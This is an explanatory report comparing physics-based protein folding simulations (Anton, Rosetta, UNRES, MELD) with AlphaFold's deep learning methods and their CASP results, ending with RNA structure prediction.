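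Simulating a millisecond of a protein's motion takes about 500 billion steps, compared with 1,600 for a ten-day forecast with ECMWF's physics model. A computer that managed 1,000 steps a second would need 16 years to finish the protein simulation. Extra machines can't work on later steps in advance because each step starts from the result of the last.

*Protein storytelling through physics* (Brini, Simmerling and Dill, 2020) traces the method's progress. The first simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered about 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and left out the water. Around 2010, simulations reached a millisecond, more than a hundred million times longer.

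### Twelve small proteins on Anton

Much of that last advance came from Anton, a supercomputer that the company D. E. Shaw Research designed only for molecular dynamics. *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues, 2010) reports Anton simulations of folding and other changes of shape. John Jumper, a co-author, later led the development of AlphaFold.

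The strongest result for pure simulation came a year later. *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen 2011) reports simulations of 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, with every atom and the surrounding water included. The team used one force field for all of them, a version of the widely used CHARMM it had modified to work across different classes of protein. Eleven of the 12 folded by themselves into their native structures. The twelfth, the Engrailed homeodomain, did not keep its native structure in the simulation, so the team replaced it with a related protein of the same shape, which did fold.

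For each protein, the team then ran one to four simulations, each covering 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond, at a temperature where the chain repeatedly folds and unfolds. Together they covered about 8 milliseconds, or 4 trillion steps of 2 femtoseconds each, and included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. To pick a predicted structure without using the experimental one, the team grouped similar shapes and took the most representative folded one. For eight of the 12 proteins, the predicted structure was within 2 Å of the experimental one, measured by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), which is the RMSE of the atoms' positions after laying one structure over the other.

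The simulations also showed that short stretches of the chain briefly take up their final form even in the unfolded state, and that a few key contacts between distant parts then hold them in place. Nine of the 11 proteins in this analysis each folded along a single route, with small variations. This helps explain how proteins avoid Levinthal's random search.

The team chose these proteins because they are small and fold unusually fast, and it already knew their structures. Many other proteins take milliseconds or seconds to fold, and simulating one second would take 500 trillion steps.

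### Rosetta's fragments

Long before Anton, David Baker's group at the University of Washington found a way to predict structures without following the motion of the atoms. Its program, Rosetta, takes each short stretch of the target sequence, typically three or nine residues, and looks for similar stretches in proteins of known structure. The shapes of those stretches become its building blocks. Starting from an extended chain, the program picks a stretch at random, gives it the shape of one of its fragments, and calculates the change in energy, ΔE. It keeps the change with probability:

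$$P = \min\left(1,\ e^{-\Delta E/T}\right)$$

The program keeps every change that lowers the energy. With T set to 1, it also keeps about 14 per cent of the changes that raise the energy by 2, which helps it escape dead ends. After many thousands of changes, it adds the missing atoms and makes finer adjustments. The group runs the procedure thousands of times with different random choices and selects its predictions mainly from the lowest-energy structures.

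Rosetta's energy function is part physics and part statistics. Some terms represent physical forces, such as the repulsion between overlapping atoms. Others reward features that are common in known proteins, using a formula of this kind:

$$E_{\text{stat}} = -\ln\left(\frac{\text{observed frequency}}{\text{frequency expected by chance}}\right)$$

If two types of amino acid appear side by side twice as often as expected by chance, each such pair lowers the energy by ln 2, or 0.69. These terms are as easy for a person to read as a force field, but they describe what proteins look like without giving a physical cause.

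Rosetta's best-known early success came in 2004 at CASP6, the sixth round of the blind test. *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction*, from the University of Washington, shows Rosetta's model of a target called T281, which was 1.5 Å from the crystal structure. Rosetta also correctly packed some of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. Such accuracy remained rare and was mostly limited to small proteins.

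Ten years later, at CASP11, the group predicted the structure of a 223-residue protein to within 3 Å, although none of its relatives had a known structure. This time the group also used co-evolution, the tendency of residues that touch each other to change together as proteins evolve. The program still used its energy function, but much of the improvement came from data about related proteins.

### UNRES in CASP

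UNRES (united residue), a coarse-grained force field from a group in Gdańsk, comes closer to a test of physics alone. It replaces each residue's atoms with two interaction sites and averages out the water. *Multiscale frameworks for exploring protein energy landscapes*, a recent review, explains that the energy in UNRES is a free energy because it includes the average effect of everything left out. The simplification makes simulations at least 1,000 times faster, and the group has simulated a virus shell of about 63,000 residues.

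At CASP13 in 2018, a new version of the force field gained more than 10 points of GDT_TS over the two previous rounds when working from sequence, according to Giełdoń, Czaplewski and colleagues (2019). *Modeling protein structures with the coarse-grained UNRES force field* (Antoniak, Biskupek and colleagues, 2021) describes the next test, CASP14 in 2020. For most targets, the group ran 48 simulations at 12 temperatures between 260 and 370 K. The program regularly swapped temperatures between simulations, so that a chain stuck in a bad shape could heat up, escape and cool again. The group then sorted the shapes into five clusters and ranked the clusters by their probability under the force field.

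The group entered three versions, which differed in the information they added to the physics. The scores are averages over each version's first-choice predictions.

| Version | Main added information | Mean GDT_TS | Rank | Change in GDT_TS since CASP13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNRES | Predicted local structure, such as helices | 29.2 | 120th | +0.5 |
| UNRES-contact | The above, plus predicted contacts between residues | 39.3 | 111th | +2.2 |
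| UNRES-template | Fragments on which other groups' automatic predictions agreed | 56.4 | 31st | +3.8 |

The UNRES result in the first row, 29 points, is the best available physics baseline in GDT_TS. AlphaFold 2's median in the same round was about 92, and about four-fifths of all groups ranked above UNRES. Even this version of UNRES was not purely physical, because most of its simulations started from structures that other groups' servers had predicted. But UNRES is a crude model, and a more detailed force field could score higher on small proteins.

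Antoniak and colleagues also measured how the score falls with the number of residues N:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = b\,N^{-a}$$

For the first two versions, the exponent a was about 0.5, so a chain four times as long scored half as much. The same increase in length lowered the score by about a quarter for UNRES-template, where a was 0.20, and by about 14 per cent for AlphaFold 2, where it was 0.11. An exponent of 0.5 is typical of a random walk, in which small errors add up along the chain and nothing corrects them.

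### MELD in CASP

MELD (Modeling Employing Limited Data) keeps all the protein's atoms and speeds up the search with hints. Some are general, for example that oily residues should gather in the centre of the protein. Most of the specific contacts such a hint allows are wrong, so MELD enforces only a set fraction of them at any moment, choosing those that fit the current shape best. Its probability for a shape x, given the hints D, follows Bayes' rule:

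$$p(x\mid D) \propto e^{-E(x)/kT}\; e^{-E_c(x)/kT}$$

E is the energy from the force field, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. E_c is a penalty for violating the active hints. It is zero for shapes that satisfy them, so the force field alone determines which of those shapes are favored.

Perez, Morrone and colleagues (2016), in *Blind protein structure prediction using accelerated free-energy simulations*, entered MELD in CASP11. MELD did well on three proteins of 67, 68 and 97 residues, with errors of 1.4, 1.5 and 2.8 Å. Its prediction for the 68-residue protein was the best of 121 entries. Its predictions for six targets longer than 100 residues were worse. At CASP13, MELD produced the best prediction for one target, T0958, though Brini and colleagues note that the simulation started from structures predicted by other groups' servers.

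For CASP14, the MELD group took its hints from trRosetta, a neural network that predicts the distances between residues. In *Accelerating Protein Folding Molecular Dynamics Using Inter-Residue Distances from Machine Learning Servers*, Nassar, Brini and colleagues (2022) report errors below 4.5 Å for 13 of 16 targets, ten of them between 115 and 250 residues long. These errors are in ångströms and cover a selection of targets, so they aren't directly comparable with the UNRES averages. They acknowledge that deep learning methods are generally more accurate and need less computing. As with spectral nudging in weather models, a network supplied much of the large-scale pattern and the simulation filled in the details.

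### Wrong energies or too little search

A folding simulation can fail because its energy formula favours the wrong shape, or because it never reaches the right one. Researchers can often tell which by starting the simulation from the known native structure. If the protein drifts away from that structure and doesn't return, the energy formula is wrong. If the protein keeps that structure, but simulations from an unfolded chain never reach it, those simulations are too short.

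The energies have to be extremely accurate because a folded protein is typically only 5 to 15 kcal/mol more stable than an unfolded one. The ratio of folded to unfolded chains depends exponentially on this difference, ΔG:

$$\frac{\text{folded}}{\text{unfolded}} = e^{\Delta G/RT}, \qquad RT \approx 0.59\ \text{kcal/mol at room temperature}$$

At a stability of 5 kcal/mol, folded chains outnumber unfolded ones by several thousand to one. If a force field makes the folded state of a 100-residue protein less stable by 0.06 kcal/mol per residue, the total error is 6 kcal/mol, and the simulated chain would spend about 85 per cent of its time unfolded. Random errors would mostly cancel out over 100 residues, but a force field uses the same constants all along the chain, so its errors tend to repeat and add up.

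The Engrailed homeodomain, which came apart on Anton, is a clear example of wrong energies. Lindorff-Larsen's team also suspected a small fault in the force field because the three proteins with the largest errors were all bundles of three helices. (For at least one of them, the simulated temperature may explain the difference instead.)

Most UNRES simulations began from the same pool of server predictions that UNRES-template used for its fragments. Those predictions scored about as well as UNRES-template did, but without the fragments to hold them in place, the simulations ended at an average score of 29. A better search would not have fixed this, since most runs started near a much better structure and moved away from it. Antoniak and colleagues blame the force field, which they say lacks interactions that coordinate distant parts of the chain. Adding predicted contacts raised the scores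 by ten points but did not slow their decline with chain length.

The evidence for insufficient search comes mainly from simulations with all atoms. Nassar and colleagues estimated how the simulated time needed to fold a protein grows with its length:

$$t_{\text{unguided}} \propto e^{0.168N}, \qquad t_{\text{guided}} \propto e^{0.023N}$$

Adding ten residues makes the search 5.4 times as long without the network's hints, but only 26 per cent longer with them. Without hints, a computer a thousand times faster would therefore add only about 41 residues to the longest chain researchers could fold. The figure for searches without hints comes from small proteins, so nobody knows how well it holds at 200 residues, but it is consistent with the fact that simulations rarely folded chains of more than about 100.

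MELD's results follow the same pattern. At CASP11, the simulations of the three short proteins each settled on one dominant shape, which was correct. The simulations of longer proteins did not settle, a sign that they had not run long enough. At CASP14, the network's hints shortened the search, and a similar force field gave the correct structure as the most probable one for much longer chains. This suggests that the energies were better than the earlier failures implied, but it is a weak test because the hints had already excluded most of the wrong shapes.

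Some failures occurred because the simulation left out a molecule. Every group at CASP11 got target T0824 wrong when predicting from the sequence alone. The protein has a positively charged hole through its middle that holds a strand of DNA, and MELD's simulation did not include the DNA. With some experimental data added, MELD gave the most accurate structure of any group. Perez and colleagues could identify the missing DNA because they had listed in their model everything they assumed to be present.

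After CASP14, the physics groups increasingly built on AlphaFold. The CASP abstract books (2022, 2024) list entries from Alberto Perez's group that combine MELD simulations with AlphaFold's predictions. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023) found that most of the best-scoring groups in 2022 used AlphaFold 2 in some way. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, calls combining physics-inspired methods with deep learning a promising trend, particularly as researchers move from single proteins to harder targets.

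## How AlphaFold predicts structures and the margin by which it won

A force field covers only the atoms of one protein and the water around them, so it leaves out a strong clue to the protein's shape from related proteins in other species. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often damages the protein unless the other changes too, so the two tend to evolve together. Rosetta and some of the physics groups in CASP used this coevolution to predict contacts, which they added to their energy formulas. AlphaFold, a series of neural networks from Google DeepMind, makes much fuller use of the same signal.

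### Finding contacts in a table of relatives

To find the signal, a program searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and lines them up so that matching positions share a column. This is called a multiple sequence alignment. The toy example below shows six positions that lie far apart along the chain, for a target and four relatives. Each letter stands for an amino acid.

| | 8 | 21 | 35 | 50 | 64 | 80 |
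|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | G | K | L | A | E | W |
| Relative 1 | G | K | I | A | E | W |
| Relative 2 | G | K | L | S | E | W |
| Relative 3 | G | E | L | S | K | W |
| Relative 4 | G | E | I | A | K | W |

Positions 8 and 80 never change, so they give no information about pairs. At positions 21 and 64, K and E swap places. K (lysine) has a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one, so they attract each other if they touch. Two E's would repel each other, and none of the five proteins has that combination. A likely explanation is that positions 21 and 64 are in contact, although they are 43 residues apart in the chain.

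Mutual information measures how strongly two columns i and j vary together:

$$MI_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_{ij}(a,b)\,\ln\frac{f_{ij}(a,b)}{f_i(a)\,f_j(b)}$$

Here f_i(a) is the share of sequences with amino acid a at position i, and f_ij(a,b) is the share with a at position i and b at position j. The formula gives 0.6 ln(0.6/0.36) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.16) = 0.67 for positions 21 and 64, and 0.01 for positions 21 and 35. But positions 35 and 50 score 0.29 for no obvious chemical reason, so five sequences are too few to distinguish contacts from coincidences. Relatives 3 and 4 may also have inherited the swap from a common ancestor, in which case it happened only once.

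Thousands of sequences would remove most coincidences, but two residues that don't touch would still vary together if both touch a third. If residues A and C each have a correlation of 0.8 with B, they could have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, higher than the 0.5 of a real but weaker contact. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that predicted contacts stayed inaccurate for many years because researchers analysed one pair at a time and could not separate direct links from indirect ones.

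Around 2010, researchers began to fit all the pairs at once, a method called direct coupling analysis. It gives every possible sequence a probability:

$$P(a_1,\dots,a_N) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\Big)$$

The h terms describe how common each amino acid is at each position, and the J terms describe direct links between positions. If the links A–B and B–C already explain why A and C vary together, the fit leaves the J for A and C close to zero. The model is large but easy to interpret, since a strong J is a predicted contact. From 2017, neural networks predicted contacts more accurately from fewer related sequences, and also predicted the distances between residues.

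### AlphaFold 1 at CASP13

The first AlphaFold entered CASP13 in 2018. It used a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to turn statistics from the alignment into a probability for each possible distance between two residues. The program then converted the probabilities into an energy formula for that one protein, roughly:

$$E = -\sum_{i<j}\ln P_{ij}(d_{ij})$$

If the network predicts a 60 per cent probability that a pair of residues is 8 Å apart and a 10 per cent probability that it is 12 Å apart, moving the pair from 8 to 12 Å raises the energy by ln 6, or about 1.8. The program added a similar term for the twists of the chain, then adjusted the chain to reduce the total energy until it stopped falling. Rosetta's statistical terms have the same form but come from counts over many known proteins, while AlphaFold's network produced new terms for each target.

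AlphaFold's median GDT_TS at CASP13 was 68.5. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives its median as 58.9 for free modelling, the category for targets with no recognisable relative of known structure. The best median in that category two years earlier was about 40.

CASP ranks groups by z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which a group's score on a target exceeds the average of all groups. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives AlphaFold a total of 52.8 in free modelling, against 36.6 for the runner-up. The lead was unusually large for CASP, but AlphaFold had the best model for only about a third of the targets. Other leading groups also used networks to predict distances.

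### AlphaFold 2, from alignment to atoms

AlphaFold 1 had two weaknesses: its network received only summary statistics of the alignment, and the distances it predicted could contradict each other. AlphaFold 2 replaced this design entirely with a network that takes in the alignment itself and outputs the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen, so training can adjust all of its parts together to improve the final structure.

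*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program first searches several databases for sequences related to the target protein. One database contains 2.2 billion sequences, many from soil and seawater. The program also looks for related proteins whose structures are known, which it can use as templates.

The network stores its intermediate results in two arrays. The alignment array has a list of numbers for each residue of each sequence. The pair array has a list for each pair of residues in the target, and *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes it as a generalised contact map. A stack of 48 blocks, called the Evoformer, updates both arrays in turn.

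Information passes from the alignment to the pairs through products. For each pair of positions i and j, the block multiplies numbers from the two columns and averages over the S sequences:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \text{Linear}\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} a_{si}\otimes b_{sj}\Big)$$

Here z is the entry in the pair array, a and b are short lists computed from the alignment array, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. Linear is a weighted sum with learned weights. If one of the numbers represented electric charge, the product for positions 21 and 64 in the toy alignment would be −1 in all five sequences, which is the pattern of a contact between opposite charges. For positions 21 and 35 it would be zero, because L and I have no charge. In the real network, training determines what the numbers represent.

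Information returns from the pairs to the alignment through attention, the weighting mechanism of transformers. Within one sequence, the weight that position i gives to position j is:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{c} + b_{ij})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{c} + b_{im})}$$

The lists q and k, each of length c, come from the alignment array, and b comes from the pair array. Raising b by 2 multiplies the weight of j relative to the other positions by e², or about 7. So when the pair array contains signs that two residues are close, the network combines more information from their columns, which can strengthen or weaken the evidence for the contact.

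The pair array also has to describe something that can exist in three dimensions. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 6 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 Å apart. AlphaFold 2 has no such rule in its code, but it has a step that makes one easy to learn. To update the pair i–j, it combines the entries for i–k and j–k over every third residue k:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + g_{ij}\odot\text{Linear}\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}\odot b_{jk}\Big)$$

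In this formula, a and b come from the pair array, ⊙ multiplies numbers in matching positions, and g is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that controls the size of the change. The network also has a second kind of triangle update, which uses attention. Jumper and colleagues found that networks with either kind alone were highly accurate, and networks with both were more accurate.

During training, the program hides or changes some letters in the alignment and scores the network on restoring them. To do this well, the network has to learn which positions vary together, without a built-in formula such as mutual information.

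### Building and checking the structure

The last part of the network, the structure module, represents each residue as a rigid triangle of three backbone atoms, with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point and face the same way. In each round, the module moves and turns each triangle based on the pair array and the triangles' current positions.

The triangles that represent residues can separate from their neighbours and pass through one another, so all parts of the protein can move into place at once. In molecular dynamics, by contrast, a chain that has folded wrongly must move out of its position with its bonds intact, which can take a very long time. AlphaFold then uses separate small networks to predict the twists of the side chains.

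The main training loss compares the prediction with the experimental structure from the viewpoint of every residue:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min\left(d_{\max},\ \left\|T_k^{-1}x_i - \hat{T}_k^{-1}\hat{x}_i\right\|\right)$$

The T's are the positions and orientations of the K triangles, the x's are the positions of the M atoms, and the hats mark the experimental values. For each triangle, the program aligns the predicted and experimental structures so that this triangle matches exactly, then measures how far each atom is from its experimental position. Errors above a limit d_max all count the same. A mirror image of a protein has the right distances between atoms but scores badly because its side chains point the wrong way.

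The network then runs again with its own output as an extra input. Jumper and colleagues call this recycling and found that it markedly improved accuracy with little extra training time.

AlphaFold 2 also predicts its own accuracy. For each residue, it outputs a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. This is an estimate of lDDT, a measure of how well the distances between nearby atoms match the experiment. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the relationship was:

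$$\text{lDDT} \approx 0.997\times\text{pLDDT} - 1.17$$

A predicted score of 90 corresponded to a true score of about 89 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so the true scores of individual proteins could differ considerably from that average. The team trained five versions of the network and used the most confident prediction for each target.

AlphaFold 2 uses a force field, the type of formula on which the simulations in the previous section depend, only to clean up the structure that its network has already predicted. Because the triangles move freely, that structure can have stretched bonds or overlapping atoms. The program removes these by shifting the atoms to lower the energy calculated with a standard force field from the Amber family. This does not improve the GDT_TS or the lDDT.

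AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein of 384 residues, excluding the database search and the final clean-up of the structure. It is much faster than molecular dynamics because it does not simulate the protein's motion, so its intermediate structures are not stages that a real protein passes through.

AlphaFold relies on an alignment of related protein sequences, and its accuracy drops sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. Going beyond 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP14 predictions without two databases of environmental sequences. Removing either one lowered the average score by less than one point, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, mostly because a few proteins lost more than 20. They suspect that the network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can refine that shape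 largely without it.

### What changed in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. AlphaFold 2's structure module could not represent these other molecules because it was built around the backbone and side chains of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 replaces it with a diffusion module that works directly on atom coordinates.

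As in GenCast, the network removes noise, but from the positions of atoms rather than from changes in the weather. With heavy noise it has to work out the overall arrangement of the atoms, and with light noise it corrects bond lengths and other local details.

The alignment also plays a smaller part. A short module transfers information from it to the pair array, and the next 48 blocks update the pairs without using the alignment again. The model still uses triangle updates. The diffusion module has no built-in rule that rotating a molecule leaves its shape unchanged, so the developers trained it on randomly rotated copies.

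If a loop of the protein could be in either of two places, a diffusion model generates one of the two positions instead of blurring them together, whereas GraphCast blurs possible storm tracks. But a diffusion model can also generate a definite structure for a stretch of chain that has none in reality. The developers reduced this problem by adding predictions from an AlphaFold 2 model to the training data, because those predictions show such stretches as long, loose loops.

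### The scores at CASP14

AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14 in 2020 and won by a far larger margin than its predecessor had. Its median GDT_TS was 92.4 overall and 87 in free modelling. The table compares it with its strongest competitors on several measures.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Strongest competition |
|---|---|---|
| Median error of the backbone | 0.96 Å | 2.8 Å |
| Median error of all atoms | 1.5 Å | 3.5 Å |
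| Average GDT_TS, 38 difficult targets | 84.6 | 66.5 |
| Average TM-score, 87 targets | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Average TM-score, 23 free-modelling targets | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Sum of z-scores, negative ones set to zero | 244.0 | 92.1 |

The errors in ångströms come from Jumper and colleagues, who left out the 5 per cent of residues that fitted worst. Bouatta and colleagues included every residue and put the median backbone error at 1.6 Å. TM-score runs from 0 to 1 and, like GDT_TS, rises as more residues are in the right place. Those figures are from *Protein Structure Prediction*, and the z-scores are from CASP's *TS Analysis*. In both sources, the runner-up was BAKER, an entry from David Baker's group.

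*Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021) compared AlphaFold with the best first-choice model that any other group had submitted for each difficult target. AlphaFold still scored 18 points higher than this combined set, and the other groups beat it on only two of the 38 targets. One of its largest leads was on ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, where it scored 87.0 and the next best group scored 42.9. But on about 40 per cent of the difficult targets, another group came within 15 per cent of AlphaFold's score.

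AlphaFold scored below 70 on only five of roughly 100 targets. Three of these were parts of complexes, in which neighbouring chains help determine a protein's shape. Laboratories had solved the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which may give less accurate structures than X-ray crystallography. Few of AlphaFold's training examples came from NMR.

The assessors also had a practical test, a receptor from a microbe whose structure Lupas's group had spent almost a decade trying to solve. The group had X-ray data, but these record only the strength of the scattered rays, and crystallographers also need their phases. A sufficiently accurate model can supply approximate phases, and the group readily solved the structure with AlphaFold's model, which had a GDT_TS of around 80. The next best models scored around 55. They had the right overall shape but differed from the true structure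 in too many places to be of much use.

BAKER, the runner-up, was also largely a learned system. It used a newer version of trRosetta, the distance-predicting network that supplied the MELD group's hints, and was more accurate than AlphaFold had been two years earlier. The gap of about 1.8 Å between AlphaFold 2 and BAKER is therefore mostly a difference between two learned systems, and physics alone was further behind.

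UNRES trailed AlphaFold by at least 55 GDT_TS points, which gives a better idea of that distance. It averaged 29.2 over all targets, while AlphaFold averaged 84.6 on the difficult ones alone. On Lupas and colleagues' rough scale, a score of about 20 means a largely random model, 50 the right overall shape, and more than 80 that many details are correct. UNRES was therefore closer, on average, to a random model than to the right shape. In CASP's ranking, its positive z-scores add up to only 2.1 over 92 protein domains (the separately folding parts into which CASP divides its targets). There is no matching figure in ångströms for UNRES. Physics-based simulation can do much better on easy cases, such as the small proteins that folded to within 2 Å on Anton.

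Part of this gap comes from the data. Any group could use coevolution, and direct coupling analysis extracts it in a form that people can read. In 2016, when groups used coevolution but deep learning had only begun to contribute, the best median score in free modelling was about 40, compared with AlphaFold 2's 87. The comparison is loose because the targets were different and the databases smaller, but it suggests that a readable method with access to related sequences would have closed only a modest part of the gap.

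Adding physics to learned predictions helped a little. The fourth-placed entry, FEIG-R2, ran molecular dynamics to refine structures from Zhang-Server, an automated system that used learned distances. This raised the average TM-score from 0.70 to 0.71.

### Single proteins after 2020

Once AlphaFold 2 was public, most groups built on it, and the scores for single proteins soon stopped rising. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one entry had the right fold for every domain in the 2024 round. Kryshtafovych found a small improvement in accuracy between 2020 and 2022 and almost none in 2024. For most proteins, the remaining difference between predicted and experimental structures is probably within experimental error, so a better model would not score noticeably higher.

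Large proteins are the main exception. In 2024 the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 domains and whole proteins that CASP assessed, and only three of those 21 came from proteins with fewer than 500 residues.

AlphaFold 3 improved little on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering* compares them on 12 targets from CASP16. The average GDT_TS was 82.5 for AlphaFold 2, 83.0 for the public AlphaFold 3 server and 83.8 for a version the team ran itself. Kryshtafovych found the same median for the public servers of both models, but AlphaFold 2 had more bad failures. It scored more than 10 points lower than AlphaFold 3 on seven targets, three of them viral proteins. The best single entry, Yang-Server, did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 by putting more work into the alignments.

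In May 2026 Biohub, a research institute in California, released ESMFold2. It builds on a protein language model, a network trained on billions of protein sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. Such a network can store patterns of coevolution in its parameters instead of finding them in a new alignment for each protein. According to *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026), ESMFold2 outperforms AlphaFold 3 at predicting protein complexes, and Biohub has used it to predict 1.1 billion structures. Martin Steinegger, a computational biologist in Seoul, asked how well it handles proteins very different from known ones, a weakness of the first ESMFold.

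By August 2026 Google DeepMind had disbanded its AlphaFold team. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that many members had moved to other work more than a year earlier, and that John Jumper had announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic. The prediction server and the database of more than 200 million structures remain online. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, was not surprised by the decision, since the company had chosen a problem with a clear test of success and passed that test.

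The next round, CASP17, concentrated on cases that remain difficult. CASP (2026) asked for single proteins that sit in cell membranes, have few known relatives or are longer than 1,000 residues. The results came out around the Rome conference in late November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their structures. The report gives ranks without scores, so it does not show whether accuracy on these harder proteins has improved.

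General-purpose AI models have also begun to predict structures. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) gave coding agents a fixed amount of time to predict a protein's all-atom structure from its sequence. The agents did reasonably well when they could search sequence and structure databases, but much worse when they could not. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) notes that such models now beat the best automated methods from the early CASP rounds, and argues that they do so by remembering proteins from their training data.

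### Training on experiments instead of simulations

GraphCast and the AIFS learned from ERA5, which ECMWF's physics code helped to produce. AlphaFold 2, by contrast, learned from structures that laboratories had measured and published by April 2018. Neither its training data nor its input comes from folding simulations.

Simulations would have been a poor source of training data for AlphaFold. A network that copied UNRES perfectly would score about 29, and more detailed simulations were too slow to fold most proteins even once. Weather researchers already had an accurate simulation that observations corrected every few hours, whereas protein researchers had a large collection of known structures that no simulation could reproduce.

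AlphaFold therefore depends much less on physics code than the weather models do. When ECMWF changed the IFS in 2026, several networks made worse forecasts until they were retrained. A new version of the Amber force field would affect only AlphaFold 2's final clean-up step. AlphaFold could probably still have been built if all work on folding simulations had stopped in 2010, but without the IFS, GraphCast would have had no training data or starting states.

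The training data contain some theory, because crystallographers use the physics of X-ray scattering to turn measurements into a structure and usually assume standard bond lengths where the data are unclear. AlphaFold 2 also learned partly from its own predictions. The team used a first version of the network to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. They then trained the final network from scratch, drawing three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from experiments. This made the final network considerably more accurate.

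Because AlphaFold 2 learned from experimental structures, it predicts the structure that a laboratory would be most likely to publish, including the influence of molecules that are missing from its input. At CASP14 it correctly predicted the shape of a site that holds a zinc ion, although it does not predict the ion. MELD, by contrast, failed on a DNA-binding protein because its simulation left out the DNA. But a scientist who runs a simulation can add the DNA, remove the zinc or raise the temperature and calculate what happens, while AlphaFold 2 has no inputs for any of these. Bouatta and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold 2 is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under conditions in which it is likely to crystallise, which may differ from its shape in a living cell.

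## Molecular problems where physics-based methods still compete

AlphaFold's widest margin was on single proteins, for which it had plenty of known structures and related sequences to learn from. Biologists have far less data on other molecular problems, such as how RNA folds or how a new drug attaches to its target. For its 2026 round, CASP chose areas in which deep learning "has yet to deliver":

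- immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to a protein from a virus
- proteins with small drug-like molecules, called ligands, attached to them
- RNA, DNA and their complexes with proteins
- molecules that take several shapes
- difficult proteins, including those with few known relatives.

The last group is the hardest to assess. AlphaFold 2 was much less accurate on proteins with few relatives, but CASP16, the 2024 round, included very few of them. The organisers also list membrane proteins as a weakness. Kryshtafovych found that recent predictions for them were as accurate as for other proteins, but the sample included only 15.

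### RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, and many RNAs fold into a definite shape, as proteins do. Most of the chain usually pairs up into double helices by the same rules as DNA. Loops, bends and unusual pairs determine how the helices fit together.

CASP's organisers say that deep learning methods for RNA and DNA are "usually no better than classical approaches", and that both fail badly without a related structure to copy. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least one of the 65 groups found the right overall fold (a TM-score above 0.45) for 21 of 36 single RNA and DNA molecules. Only two of those 21 lacked a template, meaning a similar structure that was already public. When two laboratories solve the same RNA independently and in good detail, their structures agree with a score of 0.8 to 1.0. Among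 targets without a template that close, predictions passed 0.8 for only three RNAs, all from families that biologists had studied for decades.

The groups predicted the standard base pairs well but often missed unusual pairs and contacts between distant parts of the chain. According to *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, the predicted structures were often inaccurate in the regions that matter most to the molecule's function, such as the active sites of RNA enzymes.

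The Vfold group came first, and 12 groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server on single molecules. Vfold's method is only partly physics-based. *Structural Prediction of Coronavirus s2m Kissing Complexes and Extended Duplexes* describes a version that assembles an initial model from pieces of known structures, then refines it with simplified molecular dynamics. For CASP16, the group also used AlphaFold 3, and human experts guided the work.

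In a 2025 Kaggle contest, more than 1,700 teams submitted programs that ran automatically on hidden targets, without help from human experts. Lee, He and colleagues (2025), in *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition*, report that the winning program searched for templates for some targets and used a neural network for others. When they reran it with template search alone, its average score rose slightly, from 0.577 to 0.593. On ten hard targets that Vfold's experts also attempted, the program scored 0.491 and Vfold 0.507, a difference too small to rank them on so few targets. The "classical approach" that keeps up with deep learning on RNA is therefore often template search, which copies from known structures and relies little on physics.

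Kryshtafovych thinks the networks' results are poor mainly because data is scarce, since the public archive of structures added just 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. RNA may also be harder to predict because its parts interact differently from those of a protein.

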